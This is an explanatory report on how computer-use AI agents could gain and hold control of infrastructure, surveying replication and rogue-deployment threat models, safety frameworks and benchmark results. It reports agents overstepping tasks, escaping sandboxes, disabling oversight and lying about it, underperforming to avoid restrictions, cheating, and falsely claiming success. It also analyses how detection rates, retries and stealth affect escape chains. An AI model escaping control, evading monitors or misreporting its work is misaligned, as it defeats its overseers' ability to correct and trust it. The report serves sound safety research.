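# How a capable computer-use AI agent could gain control over infrastructure: the steps and what makes each one hard

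## What would it mean for an AI agent to control infrastructure?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. Agents can browse the web, edit files, write and run programs, and administer servers. Infrastructure means the servers, networks and cloud accounts on which other services depend, and the power, water and industrial systems that computers run. An agent controls one of these systems when it can direct it repeatedly and can still do so after the owner objects. Researchers and governments usually discuss this possibility as part of loss of control, a wider subject that covers AI systems people can no longer correct or shut down.

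### How an agent operates a computer

A language model on its own only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how a program called a harness turns a model into an agent, using the example of Codex, a software agent that Bolin helps build at OpenAI. The harness runs on the user's machine and sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

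How autonomous a system must be to count as an agent is a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents on the market, requires that a system be able to make three or more tool calls without step-by-step instructions, choose its tools, and write to a computer as well as read from it.

Computer use means operating ordinary software as a person would, through a screen, mouse and keyboard or by typed commands. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a loop in which the model receives a screenshot, returns an action such as a left click at given coordinates, then receives a new screenshot and chooses again. The model has 17 actions to choose from, including typing, scrolling and zooming in on small print. OpenAI supports the same method, but for its GPT-6 Astra model it recommends having the model write short programs that control the mouse and keyboard, so that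 one request can cover a series of steps. With either method, an agent can use software designed only for human users.

In both designs, the model acts on the computer only through the customer's own application, which receives each request, carries it out and returns the result. The customer can therefore refuse a request before the application carries it out.

### Where the model runs

The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Anyone with the file and enough specialised chips can run it. Some developers publish their weights for download. Others keep the file on servers they manage and let customers send requests over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, calls this arrangement closed-weight.

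An agent built on a closed-weight model is spread across several machines. The weights sit in a data centre, the harness may run on a laptop or a rented server, and the tools may act on another machine. Each of these gives somebody a way to stop the agent. The model's developer can decline to answer its requests, and the owner of the laptop can close the harness. Whoever manages the accounts can cancel its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system who is asking).

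If such an agent took over an office server, it could run its harness there, but every decision would still depend on a response from the developer's data centre. To end that dependence, the agent would need a copy of the model's weights and hardware powerful enough to run them, and an ordinary office server seldom has the chips for a large model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights for free, so the main obstacle is hardware.

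### From access to control

Getting into a system is far from controlling it. A dental practice's appointment system can illustrate the four levels from access to control.

1. Access: the agent can open the diary and read who is coming on Tuesday.
2. The right to change: the agent can move Tuesday's patients to Thursday.
3. Control that lasts: the agent can still move patients next month, after the receptionist has restarted the computer and the practice has changed its passwords as it does every quarter.
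4. Control that survives the owner's attempt to end it: the dentist has noticed, wants the agent gone and has paid a technician to remove it, and the agent is still moving patients.

In practice, an AI agent may be able to read what is on a system without being able to change it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that can read posts on a social media site but has no permission to publish any. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a reference work for people who defend networks, defines the computer security term "persistence" as keeping access to a system "across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions".

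Plenty of harmless software has lasting access. A dental practice might give a scheduling agent a permanent account and find it useful for years. The dentist could tell that agent from one in control of the diary only by trying to switch it off. A demonstration that an agent can enter a system, or even stay there unnoticed, therefore doesn't test whether it can keep control when someone tries to remove it.

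An agent's control also depends on how hard the owner tries to remove it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they use and monitor them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

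One reason, according to the same assessment, is that agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at work where progress is easy to check. On that kind of work, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. An agent needs all three of the weaker skills to survive a determined owner's attempts to remove it. The companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of their information, and they could redact parts of it, though METR stood by its conclusions. METR also expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding describes agents only as they were in March 2026.

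Most definitions of loss of control describe something worse than an agent that is hard to remove from a dentist's appointment diary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues note, however, that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. They propose sorting cases by how severely an event affects people and how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They call the second measure persistence, a term that in computer security refers to an intruder's foothold rather than to the harm. Under their scheme, the dentist's case would be only a "deviation",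 even with the agent on the top rung, because the damage is small. An agent's control over a system therefore needs to be assessed separately from the harm it can do with that system.

How much harm an agent could do depends largely on the kind of infrastructure it controls. Digital infrastructure stores and moves information, and some of it can also host an agent. A cloud account, for example, can provide the machines that run a harness or even a model. Physical infrastructure acts on the material world through operational technology. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the American standards institute, defines this as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Its examples include building automation, transport systems and industrial control systems, which are the computers that run equipment such as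 pumps, valves and generators. A water company has both kinds of infrastructure. An agent that controlled its billing systems would control digital infrastructure but might be no closer to being able to open a valve.

### Why a test score is not a risk

Whether an agent reaches any of these levels depends on its capability, opportunity and propensity. Stix and colleagues define capability as what an AI system can do under ideal conditions, with every help and resource. Opportunity is the access, permissions and gaps in protection that the agent has in a particular setting. Propensity is how likely the agent is to attempt something when it could, and Stix and colleagues define it by what a system tends to do in real use. Most published tests of hacking or server administration measure capability.

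An employer might, for convenience, give an administrator's password to an agent that tidies shared folders. With that password, the agent can also delete the backups, create new accounts or lock out the staff. It needs no skill at breaking into computers, because the system treats it as an administrator. Without the password, the same agent would have to find and exploit a weakness in the office's defences to do the same damage, and its success would depend heavily on its hacking skill. The agent would get the same score on a hacking test in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show how much control it has.

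Suppose, for illustration, that the agent attempts something outside its instructions once in 1,000 tasks, and that 90% of these attempts succeed with the password and 2% without it. Over 10,000 tasks, it would make ten attempts in either office. On average, nine would succeed in the first office, where it has the password, and 0.2 in the second, or one in every 50,000 tasks. An agent with a lower test score could easily be more dangerous than one with a higher score if its employer had given it more passwords.

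An agent's opportunity to control infrastructure often depends on ordinary decisions, such as whether to give it a password. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a tool built for that, or provides a more general tool along with login details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the importance of the system, which it calls criticality, as well as access and permissions. It contrasts an agent with access to cloud computing, which may be able to create new computing resources for itself, with a customer service chatbot that has no such access.

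This three-part division is common, though the names vary. METR sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) starts from criminology, where several theories hold that harmful behaviour arises when motivation, ability and weak or absent control coincide. It replaces opportunity with "monitoring evasion", a model's ability to keep up a behaviour despite monitoring and intervention. All three factors are then properties of the model, which makes them convenient to test, but the framework leaves out opportunities that people create, such as an employer giving the model a password.

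The factors also affect one another. A sufficiently capable agent could create its own opportunities by exploiting a weakness or, as Stix and colleagues warn, by manipulating a poorly informed user into granting more access. The second office in the example is safer only while its defences can withstand the agent, so the missing password protects it less as agents improve.

Test scores can mislead even about capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that standard tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because real tasks are messier. It also describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and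 gave none a high rating for how well its results would carry over to real deployment. They think this gap between studies and deployment may lead people to underestimate the real risk.

### Who wants the system taken over?

Three different situations can leave much the same traces on a victim's computers.

In a directed attack, a person decides to break into a system and tells an agent to do it. The person can also supply whatever the agent lacks, such as money, accounts, a server to work from, or a new plan when the old one fails. So although a successful attack is good evidence of the agent's technical skill, it is poor evidence that the agent could manage alone.

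An agent oversteps when it exceeds its permissions to finish a legitimately assigned task. Bondarenko and colleagues, cited in *SysAdmin* (2026), told agents to beat a computer opponent at chess. Some agents that were losing manipulated the game or disabled the opponent. On real systems, the actions that METR counts as overreach include escaping the closed environment meant to contain the agent, bypassing safeguards and acquiring unauthorized resources. The agent has no evident use for the system beyond the task, so it has little reason to keep control afterwards, though it may leave accounts or running programs behind. Overstepping could also produce a rogue deployment, because METR's definition depends on the absence of human knowledge and permission, whatever the agent's purpose.

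The remaining possibility is that the agent pursues aims that neither its developer nor its user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small, harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a different aim from the one they meant to teach. A far more capable agent with unintended aims could have an ongoing reason to hide what it was doing, gather resources and resist removal, and the top rung of the ladder requires all three.

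Most public evidence, including most of what is known about the incidents of 2026, concerns directed attacks and overstepping. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The artificial scenarios are hard to interpret. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but the researchers had told them to achieve their goal "at all costs". This looks more like overstepping under strong encouragement than pursuing an aim of their own. Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence for self-preservation and strategic deception "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting results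 exist but have serious limitations. They called the evidence on autonomous replication, in which an agent creates and maintains working copies of itself without human help, "speculative" because the two studies they found had conflicting results. Better evidence may come slowly, because a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour would itself be dangerous.

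## What steps do published threat models describe?

A threat model describes how harm could happen, in enough detail that people can test or block each part. Researchers have published several for AI agents that run outside human control. These threat models differ in where the agent starts and how much it has to do for itself.

### Four versions since 2023

METR, at that time called ARC Evals, introduced the idea as "autonomous replication and adaptation", often shortened to ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it could do all of the following without human help:

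- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by online crime
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power
- set up its weights and harness on further machines, and improve itself
- notice when a plan is not working and switch to a different one

Kinniment and colleagues left stealing the weights off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if somebody had already leaked or stolen the model. An agent doesn't need to break out of its developer's data centre if its weights have been leaked, stolen or published by the developer.

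Their main concern was that replication makes every other risk harder to bound. An evaluator can ask what a non-replicating agent could do in the setting its developer has given it, but for an agent that can replicate, the evaluator has to consider years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Those copies could spend their earnings on more copies or on training more capable successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale.

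The team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude to test how close existing models were to replication, and gave each agent the same 12 tasks. The team chose tasks easier than real replication, so an agent able to replicate should have passed most or all of them. The agents succeeded in 9 of their 48 attempts, and all four failed on the same eight tasks. In one task, an agent had to make sure its program would always restart after a failure. It wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong place, then tested the script by shutting the program down. The program was a stand-in, but if it had been the real one, the agent would have shut itself down permanently.

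When a model refused a task, the overseers rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the model continue, so the results measure capability rather than propensity. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but did not think the tests could rule it out for the next generation of models.

The proposal was open to interpretation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates it to July 2023 and notes that Anthropic's version placed more emphasis on offensive abilities, such as exploiting software weaknesses and deceiving people.

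*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Clymer, Wijk and Barnes published for METR in November 2024, describes a sequence of steps. AI agents first begin running outside anyone's control. They then gather resources and multiply, withstand attempts to shut them down, and do large-scale damage once there are enough of them. The three found no decisive barrier along this path. However, METR's staff disagreed about whether such agents would ever reach a dangerous scale, and METR gave lower priority to a separate evaluation threshold for the threat.

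The finding of "no decisive barrier" is compatible with the doubts. It means that no single step looks impossible, but several moderate obstacles in a row can still stop nearly every attempt.

*RepliBench*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adapts fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to the events that would have to happen first. It identifies four abilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or computing power, replicating onto new computers, and persisting. AISI divided these further into 20 evaluations, which it ran in closed environments, simulating outside services where possible.

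AISI's list restores the step that Kinniment and colleagues had left out, taking the weights from a protected system. It also makes persistence a separate branch, defined as keeping access to the new computers and avoiding a return to human control for extended periods. It no longer lists self-improvement or the ability to abandon a failing plan as separate requirements. Omitting the latter matters because an agent can do well on fixed tasks and still not know what to do when an entire approach fails.

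METR's 2026 work on rogue deployments shifted the focus to agents inside AI companies. Such an agent already runs on the company's chips, using the company's copy of the weights, at the company's expense. It may therefore not need to earn money, rent a server or smuggle out its weights, which are a very large file. Its main difficulty is to keep running despite the company's monitoring and security.

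An agent's opportunity depends on how each company uses and monitors it, so METR assessed companies rather than single models and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product releases.

| Version | What the agent must do | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues, 2023 | Earn money, obtain computing power, install and improve itself, replace failing plans | Assumes that the weights may already be available |
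| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Get loose, gather resources and multiply, withstand shutdown, do damage | Puts the steps in order and asks how far the population could grow |
| AISI | Obtain weights, obtain resources, replicate onto computers, persist | Adds taking the weights; drops self-improvement and changes of plan as separate items |
| METR, 2026 | Run without the company's knowledge or permission, and withstand its efforts to stop that | Drops the need for outside money and hardware; adds the company's own defences |

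The newest version covers a different kind of agent from the older ones, so it does not replace them. It suits a closed-weight model working inside the company that made it. It is of little use for an agent that an outsider starts on a rented machine from publicly available weights, which is the case the 2023 definition handles best.

### How company safety frameworks treat replication

Large AI developers publish frameworks that name the capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that autonomous replication was one example of these thresholds when METR first surveyed the policies in August 2024. The main frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now have no threshold that requires safeguards for the ability to replicate alone.

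Anthropic once had a threshold for replication abilities, but replaced it in October 2024 with a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more evaluation and faster preparation, but would not automatically bring in stricter safeguards. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later decided that replication abilities at that level did not call for its next tier of protection.

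Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research and one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The last is the closest to the subject here. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The concern is that such a system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside major AI companies, where a system might tamper with the training of its successors. Such sabotage would not require the system to copy itself.

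OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI only studies this ability, as a Research Category, and sets thresholds and requires safeguards for a separate group called Tracked Categories.

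The definition also requires the agent to do all this without using capabilities that OpenAI tracks in other categories, such as cybersecurity. An agent that spread by breaking into computers would therefore come under the cybersecurity category, so this category covers only a rather narrow kind of replicator.

OpenAI would have to find that the risk from replication meets five criteria before making it a Tracked Category. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must reach the required scale. The outcome must also have been impossible with the tools of 2021, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that the threat model was not yet mature enough for replication to be a Tracked Category.

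OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revised framework that would bring together safeguards for training and deployment. It was published in August, after one of OpenAI's unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI was still applying its existing framework, under which *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. That classification brought stronger safeguards because of Astra's hacking ability, and replication played no part in the decision.

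OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. One example in the top tier is a model that "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". This is close to the older idea of replication, but with someone actively trying to stop the model. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

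Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaces the autonomy domain in the company's first framework (2024) with a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it can discover and use details of its setting, and circumvent basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including from high-risk uses inside Google. It treats a model's escape as a security problem, reasoning that measures against the theft of weights also protect against a model that tries to copy itself out.

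There is a reasonable case for dropping the separate threshold, although it doesn't address the concern from 2023. Copying harms nobody by itself, and most of the harmful things copies might do, such as hacking, have their own categories. An agent that could survive on other people's computers would probably also cross a cybersecurity threshold, because the skills overlap. But a test of one agent's hacking ability is little help in estimating the danger if nobody knows how many agents will be hacking. Each framework also binds only the company that wrote it, so none of the three applies to an agent that runs on another developer's published weights.

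### The arithmetic of a chain

An agent that has to complete several steps in a row can fail at any of them. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how skill, detection and repeated attempts interact.

Suppose there are five steps, and the agent has one try at each with a 70% chance of success. Its chance of passing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

In practice, an agent can often try again. A website that rejects its application on Monday may accept a corrected one on Tuesday. Other failures end the run, because somebody notices and cuts the agent off. Each attempt therefore has three possible outcomes: success, with probability *s*; an unnoticed failure, after which the agent can try again, with probability *u*; and getting caught, with probability *c*. The three add up to 1. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught, its chance of passing the step is:

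*s* + *us* + *u*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *u*) = *s* / (*s* + *c*)

If each attempt at a step has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of unnoticed failure and a 10% chance of getting the agent caught, and the agent can retry after unnoticed failures, it eventually passes the step 87.5% of the time. It passes all five steps 51% of the time, three times as often as without retries, with no improvement in skill. If the chance of success falls to 50% and the chance of getting caught rises to 30%, it passes each step 62.5% of the time and all five only about 10% of the time.

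| Success per attempt | Unnoticed failure | Caught | Eventually passes one step | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 17% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 87.5% | 51% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 62.5% | 10% |
| 35% | 60% | 5% | 87.5% | 51% |

Detection matters as much as skill, because the chance of completing the chain depends only on the ratio of success to capture. The agent in the bottom row succeeds half as often per attempt as the one two rows above it, but it also gets caught half as often, so it completes the chain at the same rate. It needs twice as many attempts, an average of 2.5 per step instead of 1.25, so it takes longer and probably spends more.

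Doubling the rate of detection therefore helps a defender as much as halving the agent's skill, but only if detection ends the run. If nobody reads the alert, or the defender closes one account while the agent has three others, the agent can recover from being detected as it can from other failures.

Test scores can also overstate how likely an agent is to succeed outside a test. AISI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model with only about a 7% chance on each try has a 50% chance of doing so. Failed tries have no consequences in a test. If each try also carried a 10% risk of being caught, the same agent would pass that step only about 40% of the time, even with unlimited tries.

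A single very hard step limits the whole chain. Suppose an agent always passes four steps but passes the fifth 2% of the time. Its average score is about 80%, yet it completes the chain only 2% of the time, and it can raise that rate only by improving on the fifth step. The models that AISI tested were similarly limited by identity checks, which they failed completely.

A hard step doesn't limit the agent if there is a way around it. A human accomplice could pass the identity check on the agent's behalf, and a developer that publishes its weights removes the need to steal them. A hard step is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the list of routes is complete. AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model probably can't replicate itself, given the steps AISI considered, but does not claim that a model that passed all the tasks could replicate itself from start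 to finish.

Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same 70% of runs pass every step, the chain succeeds 70% of the time rather than 17%. A model that gets better at a general skill, such as recovering from errors, might improve at every step at once, so its chance of completing the chain could rise suddenly.

Testing each step from a fresh start can overstate an agent's ability to complete the whole sequence, because it misses the effect of earlier mistakes on later steps. In one of the 2023 runs, an agent told to deceive a particular person researched somebody else with the same name, then based its message on the wrong person's life.

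Running many copies of one model raises the chance of success less than running independent agents would, because the copies share the same weights and so tend to share the same blind spots. If 20 agents each have a 10% chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. But suppose that some check stops every copy in nine settings out of ten, and that every copy passes in the tenth. The chance is then 10% for any number of copies. Even among the four agents of 2023, which did not all use the same model, two failed the restart task by overlooking the same step.

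Using more agents also gives defenders more chances to detect them. If each attempt carries a 30% risk of capture, at least one of 20 independent agents will almost certainly be caught on its first attempt. If the defender learns from that agent how to recognise the others, the rest may be worse off than a single agent working alone.

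## How well can agents operate computers over long tasks?

Most steps in these threat models are largely ordinary computer work, such as filling in forms, reading email, changing settings and installing software. By mid-2026, the best agents did short tasks of this kind about as reliably as people. They usually failed at office tasks that take a person an hour or more, but scores on long tasks rose quickly during the rest of the year.

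### How computer-use tests work

*OSWorld*, a widely used test of computer use, has 369 tasks on a real operating system with ordinary desktop and web software. Each task starts with the same files and open windows for every agent. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* explains that the agent uses the mouse and keyboard and sees either a screenshot or a structured list of what is on the screen, like those used by screen readers. When the agent stops, a script scores the task by checking the state of the computer, for example whether a document has the right contents.

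When researchers released OSWorld in 2024, human participants completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best agent 12.24%, according to a history of the test on systems-analysis.ru. The agents clicked in the wrong places, didn't know how the software worked, planned poorly and had trouble recovering from mistakes. In July 2025 the maintainers fixed faulty tasks and scoring scripts and released the corrected version as OSWorld-Verified. R&D World (2026) collected scores on this version from the companies' own documents: 85.4% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These scores are only roughly comparable with the human participants' 72%, because the participants attempted the uncorrected tasks.

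The median task in this test takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than one or two applications. In June 2026 XLANG Lab, which made the test, released a much harder successor. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It has to read a guide to the rules, find the amounts in receipts, match them to bank and email records, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what the claim should contain. Another language model plays the user, and the agent should ask the user for help if the evidence conflicts.

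Agents worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps per task. Scripts compared the computer's final state with an average of 27 checkpoints, and a language model judged the parts that needed interpretation, which made up about 12% of the score. The human baseline is a time rather than a success rate. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best on OSWorld 2.0, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available credit. That works out to an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. GPT-5.5 earned nearly as much credit, 49.5%, but completed only 13.0% of the tasks. Each attempt cost about $72 with Opus 4.8 and $26 with GPT-5.5.

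Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. In XLANG Lab's comparison by task length, no model completed any task of more than 163 minutes.

By November, scores had risen a long way. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the benchmark, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic labels these results "offline set, partial", which appears to mean partial credit on a subset of the tasks, so the closest earlier figure is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%.

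Fable 5.2's average of 89.3% includes partial credit, so we can't tell from it how many tasks the agent finished. It finished about 81% of the tasks if it earned 43% of the credit on the rest, as Opus 4.8 did, but just under half if it earned 80%.

### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

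For most tasks, METR gets its human times by paying skilled professionals to attempt them. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (other researchers have measured time horizons for hacking alone). Each agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has this form:

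*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and *k* is 1. It would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But if a single mistake could end an agent's run, the 99% horizon would matter more than the 50% one.

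The method needs tasks that the agent fails, because if an agent completes nearly everything, the results can't show the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. METR (2026) enlarged its set in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but the set soon became too easy to measure the most capable agents reliably. Understanding AI points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

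Because so few hard tasks are left, the estimates also depend more on how METR analyses the results. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff rated none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

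Length alone doesn't determine how hard a task is for an agent. In the MirrorCode test, agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and METR reports that they can complete versions of this task that would take a person weeks. Yet in June the agents in XLANG Lab's comparison finished none of the office tasks that take a person more than two hours and 43 minutes. An agent recreating a program can keep running its version, comparing the output with the original's and correcting the differences, whereas an agent filing an expense claim may get no sign that it has missed an email.

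Taking over a server and keeping control of it involves both kinds of work. The agent can find out immediately whether a program runs, but it may not learn that an administrator has become suspicious until it loses access.

### Paid projects and company research

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test made up of real freelance projects that professionals have already completed. Evaluators compare the agent's result with the professional's and count a project as automated only if the agent's is at least as good.

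| Agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The figures up to Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic published the rest. Part of the increase comes from the stronger harness that the Center gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 but not earlier models. Even so, Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests.

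Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of projects automated more than doubled, while the score on OSWorld 2.1 rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is loose. A possible explanation is that the last few errors often decide whether work is acceptable, so removing them adds little partial credit but a lot of finished work. An agent trying to keep control of a server would benefit in the same way, since a setup that is 90% complete is of little use to it.

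OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the models alone.

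Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models and answers requests. The lower figure is weak evidence that agents would fail to run copies of themselves, because they could use existing serving software, which is much easier than writing OpenAI's.

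Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such company data contradict popular forecasts of how long a task agents can handle. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measurements give horizons 33 times as long as the one Naam derives from OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolations, which go beyond anything METR has measured, but weaker evidence against the measurements. METR's human testers are new to each task and so take longer than an employee who knows the project, which makes the agents' horizons look longer than they would at a company. METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when scoring covers the whole result rather than only what a script can check.

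### What goes wrong over a long run

*OSWORLD 2.0* attributes few failures to clicking or coding. Agents usually carried out each action well enough but lost track of the overall task. They dropped conditions the user had stated, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, so an agent could keep building on an early mistake without fixing it.

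The agents had most trouble with information that they weren't given directly and had to find, remember and keep up to date. An agent running a set of accounts and servers would have to keep track of a lot of such information, including which account pays for which machine, which password somebody changed last week, and which of its own notes are out of date. A harness that shortens the record of a long run, as Codex's does, could also drop a detail the agent needs later.

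Uncorrected mistakes have probably become less common since June, because Fable 5.2 could hardly have automated 41.3% of freelance projects without catching more of its mistakes. Anthropic also says the model tests its own work and can run engineering projects for days, though this claim comes from the company selling it. Anthropic's scores don't separate lost context from other failures, so they don't show how much that weakness has shrunk.

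False reports of success became more common in at least one line of models. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for the model before it and 10% for the one before that, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts. In another case, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster disabled the timer instead.

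An agent can get credit on a test by cheating, but if it only appears to have set up a server, it won't have one to use. False reports can also mislead the agent itself. If it wrongly records that a backup is running, it may rely on that backup weeks later. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 flags results it can't reproduce, but the company's benchmark table includes no measure of false reports.

METR reported that agents were weak at stealth when they tried to avoid monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, they disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands more conspicuous, and they gave incoherent explanations. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. With only 32 examples, someone guessing would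 get 20 or more right roughly one time in ten, so the test could have missed a modest ability but is unlikely to have missed a reliable one.

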